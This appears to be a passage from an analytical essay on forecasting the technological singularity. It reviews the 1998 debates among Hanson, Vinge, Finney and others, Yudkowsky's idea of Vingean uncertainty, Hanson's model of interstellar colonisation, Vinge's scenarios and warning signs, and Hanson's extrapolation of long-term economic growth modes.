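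Leitl eventually granted that Hanson would make the better forecasts, but added "much good this will do you". Whether a better forecast does any good depends on what a person has to decide. A couple who want to leave farmland to their descendants in 2098 would want to know of a 40% chance that those descendants will not have ordinary bodies to feed, even if nobody can say what they will have instead. An engineer who wants to build something for those descendants would learn much less from the same forecast.

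Clemmensen objected that the superintelligence might admire Mark Twain and decide to bring about the world he had imagined. Twain's forecast would then be correct for the wrong reason, but he would still get a good logarithmic score, since the score depends only on the probability and the result. The usual remedy is to ask many questions, because forecasters are seldom lucky on most of them. Hanson's six questions would not help much, because their answers are related. If the descendants are uploads, their mass, their age at death and the distance they live from the old family home would all be unusual, so one lucky guess could make most of a forecaster's answers right.

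### Equal odds over every future

Clemmensen thought nobody could refine the uniform distribution. But as his list of seven motives showed, equal odds change when a forecaster divides up the same futures differently, and ignorance about those futures doesn't determine how to divide them.

The way a forecaster divides the outcomes also changes the score. A forecaster who keeps all seven entries gives the SI ending itself a probability of 2/7, or 29%. One who merges the two entries where this happens gives it 1/6, or 17%. If the SI did end itself, the first forecaster would score −1.25 and the second −1.79, although both had the same information.

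Assigning equal odds is more troublesome for measured quantities than for lists. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the median descendant in 2098 will weigh between one gram and 1,000 kilograms. Equal odds for every kilogram give a probability of about 10% of a weight under 100 kilograms. Equal odds for each of the six factors of ten in the range give 83%. Leitl's glass of water makes the second scale at least as reasonable as the first, and a forecaster who knows only the range has no reason to prefer either.

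Clemmensen's problem was even more basic, because he himself said that nobody can list every possible future. Without a complete list, assigning equal odds doesn't give a probability for any of them.

He could have withdrawn the word "uniform" and kept his main point, that nobody has grounds for preferring one future to another. But even weak grounds can justify a small improvement on equal odds. If his seven entries were the only possibilities, equal odds would give each one 14%. Someone who finds Hanson's points about selection and legacy faintly persuasive might make the probes twice as likely as each of the other six entries, which gives the probes 25% and each of the rest 12.5%. Compared with equal odds, this forecast's score is 0.56 higher if the probes go out and 0.13 lower if anything else happens. The change therefore improves the score on average if the true chance of probes is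 above about 19%. Hanson had to show only that colonisation was somewhat likelier than one chance in seven, not that it was probable.

### Unpredictable moves and a predictable result

Clemmensen asked for the probability of each *action* an SI might take, which may be the hardest thing to predict. A weak chess player can rarely predict a much stronger opponent's next move, but can predict with some confidence who will win.

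Yudkowsky, who in 1998 had refused to describe life after the singularity, later built an account of superhuman minds on this observation. It appears in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas about advanced AI. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves to build it, but they still knew that it would try to win. Yudkowsky calls this condition *Vingean uncertainty*, in which people become less sure of a program's next move and more sure of the outcome as the program improves.

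Beliefs about who will win a chess game need not come from beliefs about the moves, even though the moves produce the result. Yudkowsky shows this by inventing a second player, RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a spectator, who has no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue draws its move at random from those same probabilities. The spectator has identical expectations about the two players' next moves, but very different expectations about who will win.

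The difference also appears when a player makes a move that the spectator thought unlikely. If the player is Deep Blue, the spectator should suspect that the move is good and that the opponent is in more trouble than before, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a bad one picked by chance. A person with unlimited computing power could trace every line of play to its end, and could then learn everything there is to know about the result from the probabilities of the moves. People cannot do this, so they have to rely on what they know about how Deep Blue chooses its moves.

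Under the logarithmic score, a spectator who gives each of 20 possible moves a 5% probability scores −3.0 per move, or about −120 over 40 moves. If the same spectator gives Deep Blue a 95% chance of winning and it wins, that forecast scores −0.05. Judged by the move forecasts alone, the spectator would seem to know nothing about the game, despite having correctly predicted the winner before it began.

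This answers the argument that an SI's world must be unpredictable because its actions are. It does not fully answer Clemmensen, whose argument started from motives. The spectator knows that Deep Blue's goal is to win, but Clemmensen denied that people could know what an SI wants. Yudkowsky replies that people may be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals. If explorers found a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. That guess is reasonable, but it is only about means, and even explorers who understood every cable would not know whether the machine was a hospital or a weapon.

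### Hanson's forecast of colonisation

When Leitl jokingly asked for the algorithm that assigns numbers to future events, Hanson offered *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), a paper he had first announced to the list that March. In it, he tries to predict how a civilisation would spread among the stars without first deciding what its members want. If the approach works, it avoids Clemmensen's difficulty altogether.

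In the model, "seeds" travel through space, land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies and launch new seeds. Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that technology has stopped improving. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first keeps it. Colonies have varied values, or values that can change, and are independent enough to act on them. The process must also run long enough for selection to determine which colonies are at the front before it meets a wave from somewhere else.

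Whether a colony's line grows depends on a single ratio:

G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the resources a colony has saved for launching seeds, C is the resources each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the flight. G is then the number of successful offspring. If a colony has saved enough for 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, G is 2. Some of its descendants could then launch sooner, with less saved, or fly further and lose more seeds, without dying out. Those that did would pull ahead and become the new front. This process stops only when G falls to 1, because colonies could then gain no more speed without dying out. At a stable front, therefore, each colony's seeds found just one other colony on average.

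Hanson calculates that if a seed faces the same risk of destruction in every light-year, halving that risk reduces A to its square root. If only one plain seed in a trillion would survive, making seeds twice as hard to destroy raises the survival rate to one in a million, and doubling their toughness again raises it to one in a thousand. Colonists at the front would pay enormous sums for tougher seeds. Under the same assumption about risk, they would not leave an oasis until growth there had begun to slow.

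Hanson compares interstellar colonisation to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fell behind would hurry after the front instead of staying to build lasting civilisations. Large regions behind it would be quiet, with plenty of unused material and an occasional untouched star system. Hanson points out that our own surroundings look much like this. A survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light.

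If an alien wave has already passed this way, astronomers could test the model long before 2098. They should eventually find a distant wall of fresh activity, a shortage of the resources that allow the fastest growth, and the remains of mines and crashed seeds. The model could still be right if they find none of this, because Hanson accepts that civilisations able to start a wave may be very rare.

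The paper is also some evidence in the dispute about 1898. Its argument starts from the limit that the speed of light puts on travel, which Einstein's theory of relativity established in 1905. Hanson's ancestor could not have given that reason, so people had learned at least one thing since 1898, besides the likelihood of a singularity, that was relevant to the later world.

Clemmensen objected that an SI might not want to expand and that there might be only one. The first objection is partly mistaken, because the model does not require every colony to want expansion. If 999 colonies in 1,000 prefer to stay where they are, the descendants of the remaining one will make up the frontier.

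His second complaint is stronger, because there would be nothing to select among if all SIs came to want to merge. In September 1996 Clemmensen had suggested that each star system might have one SI and that all of them might have concluded that star travel was uneconomical. Hanson asked for a plausible process that would make so many minds converge on a preference that gave almost no weight to long-term returns. Clemmensen's appeal to introspection in 1998 did not supply one. Distance also makes a merger awkward, because a mind spread over the Sun and the nearest star would wait more than eight years for a reply from its other half. But SIs could agree on a common plan before they separated and follow it with little communication.

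Hanson came to treat his result as depending mainly on coordination. His 1998 paper already lists coordination among colonies as a matter for later work. Hanson (2003) told the list that nobody takes over evolution in the long run "short of a unified control over the universe". Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, wrote that our descendants' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. The number of generations matters too. *Space races*, a later study of fast settlement, compares it with an alternative in which colonists travel very long distances in few steps. Competition then has fewer generations in which to shape the colonists and may lead to different strategies.

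The prediction that something will spread through space is more robust than the prediction that it will burn everything on the way, because only competing colonists have a reason to waste most of the matter in a race. A single planner with almost any use for matter has a reason to go and get it. Bostrom doubted that there would be competitors, but he still expected the superintelligence to start a wave of colonisation at a large fraction of the speed of light.

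### Fog and horizon

On 20 July Hanson used the same comparison to argue against the idea of a wall blocking our view of the future. He argued that people knew more about 2098 than their ancestors had in 1898, and that in ten years they would probably know even more. In his commentary on Vinge, he instead described a "fog of possibilities" into which vision fades, as it always has.

The conclusion does not quite follow. Hanson was describing what happens as people make forecasts at later dates, while those who believed in a horizon were talking about the dates being forecast. Knowledge of 2098 could improve a little every year and still be far worse than knowledge of the last year before the singularity.

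Two days later, Hanson observed that a prediction made at time A about a later time B gets harder as the gap between A and B grows, whatever the two dates are. Leitl seemed to be making the stronger claim that there is a special time S, and that predictions made before S about times after it involve an extra difficulty. Hanson wanted an argument for that extra difficulty and complained that he kept hearing only that prediction is hard.

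Leitl's answers were weak. He thought the range of possible developments "suddenly explodes", which restates the claim, and that gods are by definition incomprehensible to people. He wrote that if he could predict a posthuman's actions, it would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson replied that there is a vast region between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. Deep Blue, for example, falls in that region. Hanson added that if gods are incomprehensible by definition, somebody needs to explain why there will ever be any.

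Still, it is hard to tell in advance whether predictability will fade gradually or end at an absolute limit. Imagine a forecaster in 1998 who believes in such a limit and thinks it equally likely to arrive at any time between 2005 and 2030, the range Vinge had given. The chance that the limit has already arrived rises by four percentage points a year, to 40% by 2015 and 100% by 2030. Because nobody knows when the limit will arrive, this forecaster's confidence fades gradually over those 25 years, as it would if predictability itself faded gradually.

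It also matters that Hanson measured the gap between A and B in years. A distant year is hard to predict mostly because so much changes before it comes. If a century's worth of change took a single year after S, predicting one year past S would be about as hard as predicting 2098 was in 1998. Hanson could call this ordinary fog and Vinge a wall, but they would disagree only about how fast the world changes after S.

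## Forecasting with scenarios and warning signs instead of numbers

Vinge expected a point beyond which the future could not be predicted. To think about the years before it, he imagined several scenarios, knowing they could not all come true, and looked for early signs of which one was unfolding.

### Stories that contradict one another

In 1998 Vinge warned his commentators that the conjectures in his replies were inconsistent, and added that this is natural for scenarios. A scenario describes one way the future might go, and its author need not believe it. Vinge wanted his scenarios to suggest symptoms to watch for and the safest strategies.

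In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) later told an audience of programmers to distrust any extrapolated trend, however sophisticated, and any single grand projection, and to work out a variety of credible scenarios instead. He admitted that no set of scenarios covers every surprise, but hoped that people who prepared several would be more flexible than people who relied on one. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vinge (2012) advised choosing scenarios at the extremes of what one can believe.

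Vinge's 2005 talk described four scenarios. In the first, a disaster, perhaps an electromagnetic pulse attack, knocks out the semiconductors that almost everything now depends on. In the second, progress in hardware levels off and programmers spend their lives patching old code. The third is the singularity, and in the fourth, governments use computers to enforce the law everywhere. To prepare for the first, Vinge recommended encouraging hobbyists who can build equipment without semiconductors, because they might save civilisation. This takes few enough resources to be worth doing even if a collapse is unlikely, so nobody has to settle on a probability first.

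Three of the four scenarios correspond to Moore's law collapsing, leveling off or continuing. Vinge had warned about trends, but he still used three extrapolations in place of one.

### The ranking of September 1998

On 16 September 1998, Hanson forwarded a message to the list for Vinge, who divided the possibilities into three "for planning purposes": no singularity, or none that anyone recognises; a hard takeoff; and a soft takeoff. Vinge then ranked some more specific outcomes from most to least probable, as he saw them the previous morning, but called it "really foolish" to bet so early.

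| Place | Outcome | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution | Vast numbers of small networked processors, many of them inside everyday objects, become superhuman together |
| 2 | No singularity | Nobody gets beyond software engineering or learns to manage complexity |
| 3 (tied) | Intelligence amplification | People become superhuman by working ever more closely with computers |
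| 3 (tied) | "Metaman" | Humanity and its machines grow into a single organism, probably with a very gentle takeoff |

He left fifth place blank. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a logarithmic score for the list, but the order still commits him to the view that the singularity was more likely not to happen than to come by either of the routes in third place.

AI in the ordinary sense, the first route in Vinge's 1993 essay, is missing from the top places. As of December 2026 that looks like a mistake, because the most capable systems are large AI models running in data centres, not swarms of small chips. Vinge (2010) did list AI first among the paths to the singularity, and now called the swarms "Digital Gaia". Two years later he thought there was a good chance that people working together over the internet would reach it first.

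Vinge gave only brief reasons for expecting a hard takeoff. In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo quoted, he cited the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread rapidly across the internet in 2003, and the rise of humans, who could change things far faster than other animals. Neither example is strong support for his view. The worm shows how quickly a finished program can spread, which is little evidence of how quickly anyone can invent a better one. Early humans were fast only by the standards of evolution, and took many thousands of years.

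Vinge thought a hard takeoff would come without obvious warning, so watching for symptoms is least useful in the scenario he considered most likely. The signs he named could at best show that the conditions for a hard takeoff were building up.

### Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's law

Vinge described the second failure scenario in the most detail. In his reply to More, he imagined that it was 2050, no singularity had happened, and somebody had to write an essay explaining why this had been obvious all along. His candidate explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the idea that software's maximum capability grows only with the logarithm of hardware power.

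Suppose hardware doubles in power every two years, which makes it about a thousand times more powerful every twenty. If its power today is 1,000 in some unit, and the effectiveness of software is the base-10 logarithm of that number, then effectiveness is 3 today, 6 in twenty years, 9 in forty and 12 in sixty. After sixty years, the hardware is about a billion times as powerful and the software is four times as effective. If we chose a unit in which today's hardware scores 10, the software would end up ten times as effective. Vinge knew about this weakness and called his own wording a bungle because it gave no quantitative meaning to "effectiveness". He did not claim that the principle was true.

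Even if software improved only with the logarithm of hardware performance, its progress would slow but not stop as long as hardware kept improving. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described how hardware progress could stop too. In his scenario, ambitious software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. Customers then stop paying for advanced hardware that nobody can exploit, and manufacturers relax their schedules. Moore's law fails although no physical barrier is in sight, and research in materials science stagnates for lack of better computers. Memory and other simple, regular hardware is the last to stop improving. People call the period the "Age of Failed Dreams", and in 2040 elderly nerds in retirement homes ask where the singularity was.

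### Comparing the signs with the record

Some of Vinge's signs are more informative than others. He expected painful software disasters in the Counterpoint scenario, but he noted that some would happen on the way to a singularity too. For illustration, suppose an observer considers the two scenarios equally likely and gives disasters a 99% chance under the Counterpoint and a 90% chance on the way to a singularity. Seeing disasters would then lower the observer's probability of a singularity only from 50% to about 48%. Seeing a sign with an 80% chance of appearing on the way to a singularity and a 20% chance under the Counterpoint would raise it from 50% to 80%.

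Vinge thought the methods that programmers use would be a sign of this more telling sort. If building large systems remained a matter of deterministic "software engineering", he would bet on the Counterpoint. If the most powerful hardware began to run on non-deterministic methods borrowed from biology, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years the best description of the most powerful systems might be in terms of animals. He thought people would accept such unpredictability even where lives were at stake, as they had long done with real animals. (His example was Lassie.)

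This sign has appeared, roughly on time. Fifteen years from 1998 was 2013, and in 2012 a neural network, a program loosely modelled on connected brain cells, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Developers of today's leading AI models train neural networks on huge numbers of examples and adjust them with feedback, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. The models may answer the same question differently on different occasions. In 2005 Vinge had listed "training/teaching" among the forms that programming might take, along with evolution, embryology and sociology.

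Conventional engineering has survived alongside training, as he also expected. He thought some programs would be simple enough for mathematical proof and many others would suit ordinary engineering. He reserved the new methods for what he called "Mongo Projects", very large systems with vague specifications whose customers are still sure they will recognise success. The rise of trained systems is strong evidence against the story in which nobody gets beyond software engineering, but weaker evidence for a singularity, because trained systems may have limits of their own.

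Demand for hardware is also evidence against the Age of Failed Dreams. The largest technology companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI, and they would hardly have bought so many chips if they could not exploit better ones. Processor clock speeds did stop climbing at their old pace in the first decade of the century, about when the 1993 essay had said hardware would run into trouble if there was to be no singularity. But Vinge had expected the cause to be a failure to automate design. The problem was mainly heat, and manufacturers got round it by running many processors side by side.

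His signs from the labour market are harder to interpret. In the version of the 1993 essay that he gave NASA, Vinge wrote that automation would replace "higher and higher level jobs" and described true technological unemployment as something people were already seeing. In the magazine version, he moved it to the future. By 1998 he required that the unemployment persist, and he did not count jobs moving from one sector to another. The American unemployment rate was about 4.5% both that year and at the end of 2025. The rate excludes people who have given up looking for work, so it could miss some of what Vinge had in mind, but it does not support the idea that lasting technological unemployment had arrived by the end of 2025. AI systems have since become much better at skilled work, and it will take years to learn whether any jobs they eliminate are gone for good.

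The last sign of an approaching singularity is that the most effective research organisations no longer face crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. Vinge gave this sign in reply to Sandberg, who had argued that rich countries could afford the scientists and engineers who make growth faster still. By December 2026 AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research, and evaluators have begun to measure how much this speeds up the work. But the shortage of people has not clearly ended. Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers more than $100 million each in 2025, which a company with an adequate substitute for them would not do. This sign has appeared in part, and more clearly than the one about unemployment.

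### How Vinge's dates have fared

Vinge's 1993 essay makes two claims about timing that people tend to confuse. One is a thirty-year forecast, which expired in March 2023. The other is a range of dates that would not surprise him, from 2005 to 2030. When friends asked in 2010 whether the singularity was on schedule, he stood by the range.

Vinge's thirty-year forecast was wrong by his own standard. In talks in 2007 and 2010, he described the event as the creation of beings that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". No such being existed in 2023 or exists now, in December 2026, although AI systems outdo most experts at some kinds of mathematics and programming. His wider range, from 2005 to 2030, could still prove right, since the event did not happen before 2005 and four years remain. Good's forecast, that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be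 built in the twentieth century, has missed by a wider margin.

Vinge's dates deserve more credit than the argument behind them. In 2012 he said that combining Moore's law with an estimate of the brain's computing power gave at least half of a good reason for dating the singularity. He called both numbers "highly dubious" and added that nobody had a good idea of what software would be needed. A 25-year range covers much of this doubt but not all of it, because with a two-year doubling time, the lowest and highest estimates from the 1992 workshop put the arrival of brain-like hardware about 46 years apart.

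### Porter's matrix and Bostrom's tracks

In a 1998 commentary, Mitchell Porter suggested a more systematic way to invent singularity scenarios. He would collect all the scenarios, including those in which nothing happens, and find the assumptions on which they differ. The question that each assumption answers becomes one axis of a "scenario matrix". Each cell represents one combination of answers, and an empty cell is a kind of scenario that nobody has thought through.

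A small example needs only two questions: whether the takeoff is hard or soft, and whether it produces one superintelligence or several.

| | One superintelligence | Several superintelligences |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard takeoff** | Clemmensen's partnership of people and computers gains control of industry within weeks | Vinge's arms race, in which two states take enormous risks in the final hours |
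| **Soft takeoff** | (empty) | More's superintelligences join the economy and work mostly at its pace |

To fill the empty cell, somebody has to imagine, for example, a government that owns the only superintelligent machine and improves it slowly over ten years, and then explain what stops its rivals from catching up. Perhaps the government buys them out or outlaws them. Clemmensen could ignore this problem because his superintelligence needed only weeks, so filling the cell reveals an assumption that his story left unstated.

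Vinge liked this "spreadsheet" approach, although he thought planners sometimes do better with three or four scenarios. The matrix grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no questions already produce 1,024 cells. It also doesn't show which cells are likely, and treating them as equally likely would bring back the problem with equal odds. Porter wanted to move on to numerical models. He hoped for world models that covered population, the economy and the environment together with uploading and nanotechnology, with explicit assumptions about how hard it is to increase intelligence. He added the programmer's warning "Garbage In, Garbage Out".

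Bostrom's track hypothesis forecasts where events will end up but not how they will get there. The forecaster begins with the values that many of the most influential people are fairly likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value has an attractor, Bostrom's term for the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. He expects events that are on the track towards an attractor to continue until they reach it, as matter throughout the colonised part of space is gradually, or perhaps very quickly, rearranged to suit the value. The forecast is therefore a short list of possible end states, one for each plausible value.

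Suppose the builders could plausibly hold only one of two values, creating as much pleasure as possible or keeping the Earth and its people safe and much as they are. Pursuing the first would fill space with whatever physical structures feel the most pleasure. Pursuing the second might leave most of space alone, apart from a guard around the Earth and a store of fuel. Someone who thinks the builders are twice as likely to want pleasure would give these futures probabilities of two-thirds and one-third, without needing a date or a growth rate.

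The hypothesis works best if a single value wins outright. But few people want to see just one value maximised, and groups with different values may strike a bargain. If the two groups in the example can divide space in any proportion, there is a continuous range of possible end states instead of two. The forecaster would then have to predict the bargain, which depends on the balance of power along the way, and so on the events that the hypothesis was meant to let the forecaster skip.

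### Whether growth is the right thing to measure

In September 1998 Hanson called the timing of the change the central issue. He suggested measuring progress as economists usually do, for instance by the growth of world output. Several others thought a growth figure could miss what mattered.

Alexander Chislenko had once watched such curves himself but had stopped trusting them. He recalled that people first worried about the population explosion, then plotted energy use when population growth slowed, then turned to expansion into space, and later to computer memory and speed. In his view, people watch whichever quantity is about to peak because it is the hottest trend, and all of history then looks like preparation for it. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Chislenko also doubted that computing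 power would be enough by itself. If people could model a small insect in 1998, a million times the memory and speed forty years later might only let them model many insects very fast.

This is a good reason not to choose a curve for its steepness. Vinge accepted the point about fashion but thought computing was a special case, because powerful computers have a plausible connection with superhuman intelligence. His defence is reasonable because it rests on what computers might do rather than on the shape of the graph. But it depends on that connection being real, which the graph cannot show.

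Sullivan thought that an enormous change could happen without showing up in economic statistics. He argued that Western companies and markets already combine people into superhuman organisations, which form, dissolve and recombine as projects require. Direct links between brains would transform individuals, and might even dissolve humanity into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities". Yet the larger organisations would work much as before, but more efficiently, and an economist might record only a modest rise in national output. Output measures the value of what is produced, so a change in who or what produces it need not affect the total much.

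This shows that growth is a poor test for Sandberg's transcension, in which people become something more than human. It does not support Vinge's claim that progress will become far more rapid. Anyone who makes that claim has to say what will progress faster, and output could still grow at an ordinary rate in Sullivan's example.

In his posts to colleagues that month, Finney did propose another measure. He compared the total power of the world's computers with that of its brains, and expected computers to make up most of the combined total within a few decades. If their problem-solving methods were also as good as human ones, humanity's ability to solve problems might grow by factors of thousands, then millions, then billions. Economic growth might not reflect this, because existing technology and human conservatism would hold it back. New ideas would leave the laboratories much faster than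 society could absorb them. The result might be a "social shear", with some people pushing ahead as fast as they could, others hanging back and still others trying to hold society together.

Hanson replied that economic growth had been like this for a long time. There had always been many more ideas than anyone could put into practice, and the rate at which society absorbs change had long been a limit. As for Finney's measure, total computing power would double perhaps every two years if it kept growing at its present rate even after it dominated the economy. Hanson was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

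Hanson was right that a backlog of ideas is nothing new. But Finney had predicted that the backlog would grow much faster than before, and a strain that people have always lived with can still become too great for them. Hanson's arithmetic is a stronger objection. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows by about 41% a year, which would be astonishing for an economy but is far too slow to transform the world within days. A transformation that fast would require computing power to start growing much faster, and Finney had not argued that it would.

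Hanson had been trying to get such an argument from Vinge. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as processors get faster, and he saw two problems with this. Progress had accelerated greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, although the processors, human brains, ran no faster. Computers had also become enormously faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney suggested that computers might still be too weak to make a difference and that there might be a threshold. Vinge's message, which Hanson forwarded on 16 September, contained the three-way division and the ranking but did not address either problem.

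Hanson began his reply with "O.K. Uncle", an admission of defeat, and gave up trying to focus the debate because Vinge was "not willing to elaborate on or defend" his opinions about timing and speed. He compared Vinge with Eric Drexler, who had written at length about nanotechnology. As far as Hanson knew, Drexler too had expressed dramatic opinions about timing in private but had never defended them in public.

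The complaint is a little unfair about the dates, because Vinge had published them with his reasons in 1993 and was still taking responsibility for them in 2010. Hanson was right about the speed of the change. Vinge had put a very hard takeoff at the top of his list without explaining why it should take hours instead of decades.

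## Extrapolating from past changes in the growth rate

While Hanson was pressing Vinge to explain why change should suddenly speed up, he was preparing his own argument that it might. World output has twice begun to grow far faster than before, first when people took up farming and then when they took up industry. If a third jump resembled those two, its size and rough timing could be estimated from the historical record. Hanson (1998) set out this calculation in a draft of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* dated 11 September 1998, in the middle of the list's debate on Vinge, and kept revising it until December 2000. The figures below are from the May 2000 version unless another date is given.

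### Two million years of output

Nobody measured world output until modern times, so Brad DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, estimated earlier output from population. In societies close to subsistence, population grows faster when income per head is higher, so DeLong could infer income per head from population growth and multiply it by population. His premodern output figures are therefore mostly population figures in another form. He also raised output since 1800 by a factor of four to allow for better products, and Finney was alarmed that the data included such a subjective adjustment.

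Hanson kept most of DeLong's series but replaced three estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, all from a single 1960 article, with two newer ones. The newer estimates are about ten thousand people around two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 data points.

He then described this history as a sequence of *growth modes*, long eras in which output grows at a roughly steady rate. The simplest such description adds up several quantities that each grow exponentially. Suppose an old economy of size 1,000 doubles every century, and a new one of size 1 doubles every decade. After a hundred years, the old economy is about twice as large as the new one, at 2,000 to 1,024. After two hundred years, the new one is more than 250 times as large as the old one, and the total grows at the new economy's pace.

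Hanson needed four such terms to match the data, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Three correspond to hunting, farming and industry. The 58-year term, which dominates from 1730 to 1903, has no obvious meaning and seemed to be needed only because industry took over more gradually than a simple sum allows.

To get rid of it, Hanson combined the terms with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

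C = (x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>

Here x is the old mode's output, y is the new mode's and C is the total. When a equals 1, this is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch between modes sharper, as when two ways of life compete for the same land, while an a close to 0 makes it very slow, as when each mode helps the other. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with a weight of y<sup>a</sup> / (x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup>) on the new mode. Hanson combined hunting with farming this way, then combined the result with industry.

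| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of output due to the mode | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 (of brain size) | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152-fold | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144-fold | 9.2 so far | 0.094 |

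The top row is for comparison. The largest animal brains grew roughly exponentially for 550 million years, and Hanson thought an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until brains were large enough.

The two values of *a* describe very different transitions. Measured by the time the new mode's weight takes to rise from 10% to 90%, the transition to farming lasts about 2,400 years. The transition to industry lasts about 430 years, from 1806 to 2234, although an ordinary sum with the same doubling times would need only 40. According to this fit, the industrial revolution is about half over.

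### Finney's puzzle about 2019

Hanson (2000), in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, told the list on 22 March that he now "basically" predicted a singularity within the next century. Finney replied the next day that the paper was "truly amazing to consider", but the draft's date for when industry began to dominate, 2019, looked to him like a typing error. Farmers were a tiny part of the American population, so he asked whether the world's farms could still produce more than its industry. He also doubted that industry could double every 6.3 years, since the Dow Jones share index had taken about 15 to 20 years to double for most of the century.

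Hanson answered the doubt about speed by explaining that halfway through a transition, the growth rate is only half its final value. A doubling time of 15 years over the previous half century was therefore consistent with an eventual doubling time of 6.3 years. He called the question about farming a good one and said he would try to look into it.

In the formula, when x and y are equal and a is 0.094, total output is 2<sup>1/0.094</sup> times either of them, or about 1,600 times. The two terms therefore cannot be sectors whose outputs add up to the total, and statistics on farm production have no bearing on the date. But this also means that nobody can observe the two terms separately.

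By May, Hanson had given up the literal reading. He suggested that the new mode might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, because the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750 and the number of American engineers about every 10. These rates roughly match the doubling times he wanted to explain, but he picked them after he knew those times, and he said the match was only weak evidence.

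### Calculating the next jump

Hanson assumed that the speed-up of each new mode comes from the same range of possibilities as earlier ones. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 2,300 days. Dividing it by the three speed-ups in the table gives 15, 9 and 16 days, which Hanson reported as 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

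To estimate when the next mode would arrive, he first asked how many times output had doubled because of each mode. Hunting accounts for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6, but industry had already produced 9.2. If industry were to produce only as many doublings as one of the two earlier modes, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Only a comparison with the 16 doublings of animal brains puts it in the future, in 2072.

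Hanson also tried a different rule, which counts how many times a mode's own term doubles while it dominates. Farming's term doubled about 7.6 times between 4856 BC and 2020. If industry's term also doubles 7.6 times from 2020, once every 6.3 years, the next mode begins 48 years later, in about 2067. The same calculation gives 2075 using the number of doublings for hunting and 2120 using the number for brains. These dates look more sensible than 1976, mainly because they have not already passed, but the history gives no reason to prefer this rule.

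He illustrated the change with a new growth mode in which the economy doubles every 2.3 weeks and whose effect becomes noticeable in 2041. The new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040. Even a careful observer of growth statistics would have about six years' warning. This change is much more gradual than the hundred-hour one Vinge once suggested.

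Hanson also asked what someone with data only up to 1900 would have forecast. The sum of four exponentials forecasts that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version, which Hanson preferred, gives only 22-fold, mainly because it puts the transition to industry in about 2060 instead of 2020. Its doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, hardly differs from the later estimate of 6.3. Hanson concluded that the model's dates are less reliable than its speeds. An error of 40 years in the transition to industry would also move the forecast of 2067 by 40 years.

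### A forecast that kept moving

Hanson (1998) announced the idea to the list on 5 June of that year in *Long-Run Growth Trends*. The forecast changed a good deal afterwards.

| Version | When the new mode might come | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | Within 50 years or so | One month to four years |
| September 1998, as Finney summarised it | Within a few decades | Two years, perhaps followed by something more dramatic |
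| March 2000 | Within a century | Weeks |
| May 2000 | Within a century | Perhaps as short as two weeks |
| December 2000 | Within a century | Days |
| 2008 | Already overdue, or about 2075 | A week to a month |
| After the release of ChatGPT | Within a few centuries | A few months or less |

Much of the early movement comes from the choice of curve. The sum of exponentials includes the puzzling 58-year term, so it contains two small jumps, of about 15-fold and 4-fold, as well as the large ones. Dividing 15 years by the possible speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The CES formula removes the 58-year term and the small jumps, leaving only the forecasts of one to two weeks. The two curves fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but their forecasts differ by a factor of up to 160.

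Hanson also became less confident. In May he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. By December he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one, which fits the evidence better.

### A strong argument without a mechanism

On 27 September 1998, Hanson told the list that this was the strongest case he had heard for anything like a singularity. He gave it "substantial credence", although it left a lot of uncertainty. Finney had just pointed out that such changes were hard to believe in without a model of why they should occur. Hanson agreed that a theory would add much more confidence, and sketched one. In his sketch, growth is limited by how fast the labour force can grow, and uploads or AIs would remove that limit. Growth would then depend on how fast labour could be made more productive, which might be the rate at which computer hardware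 improves.

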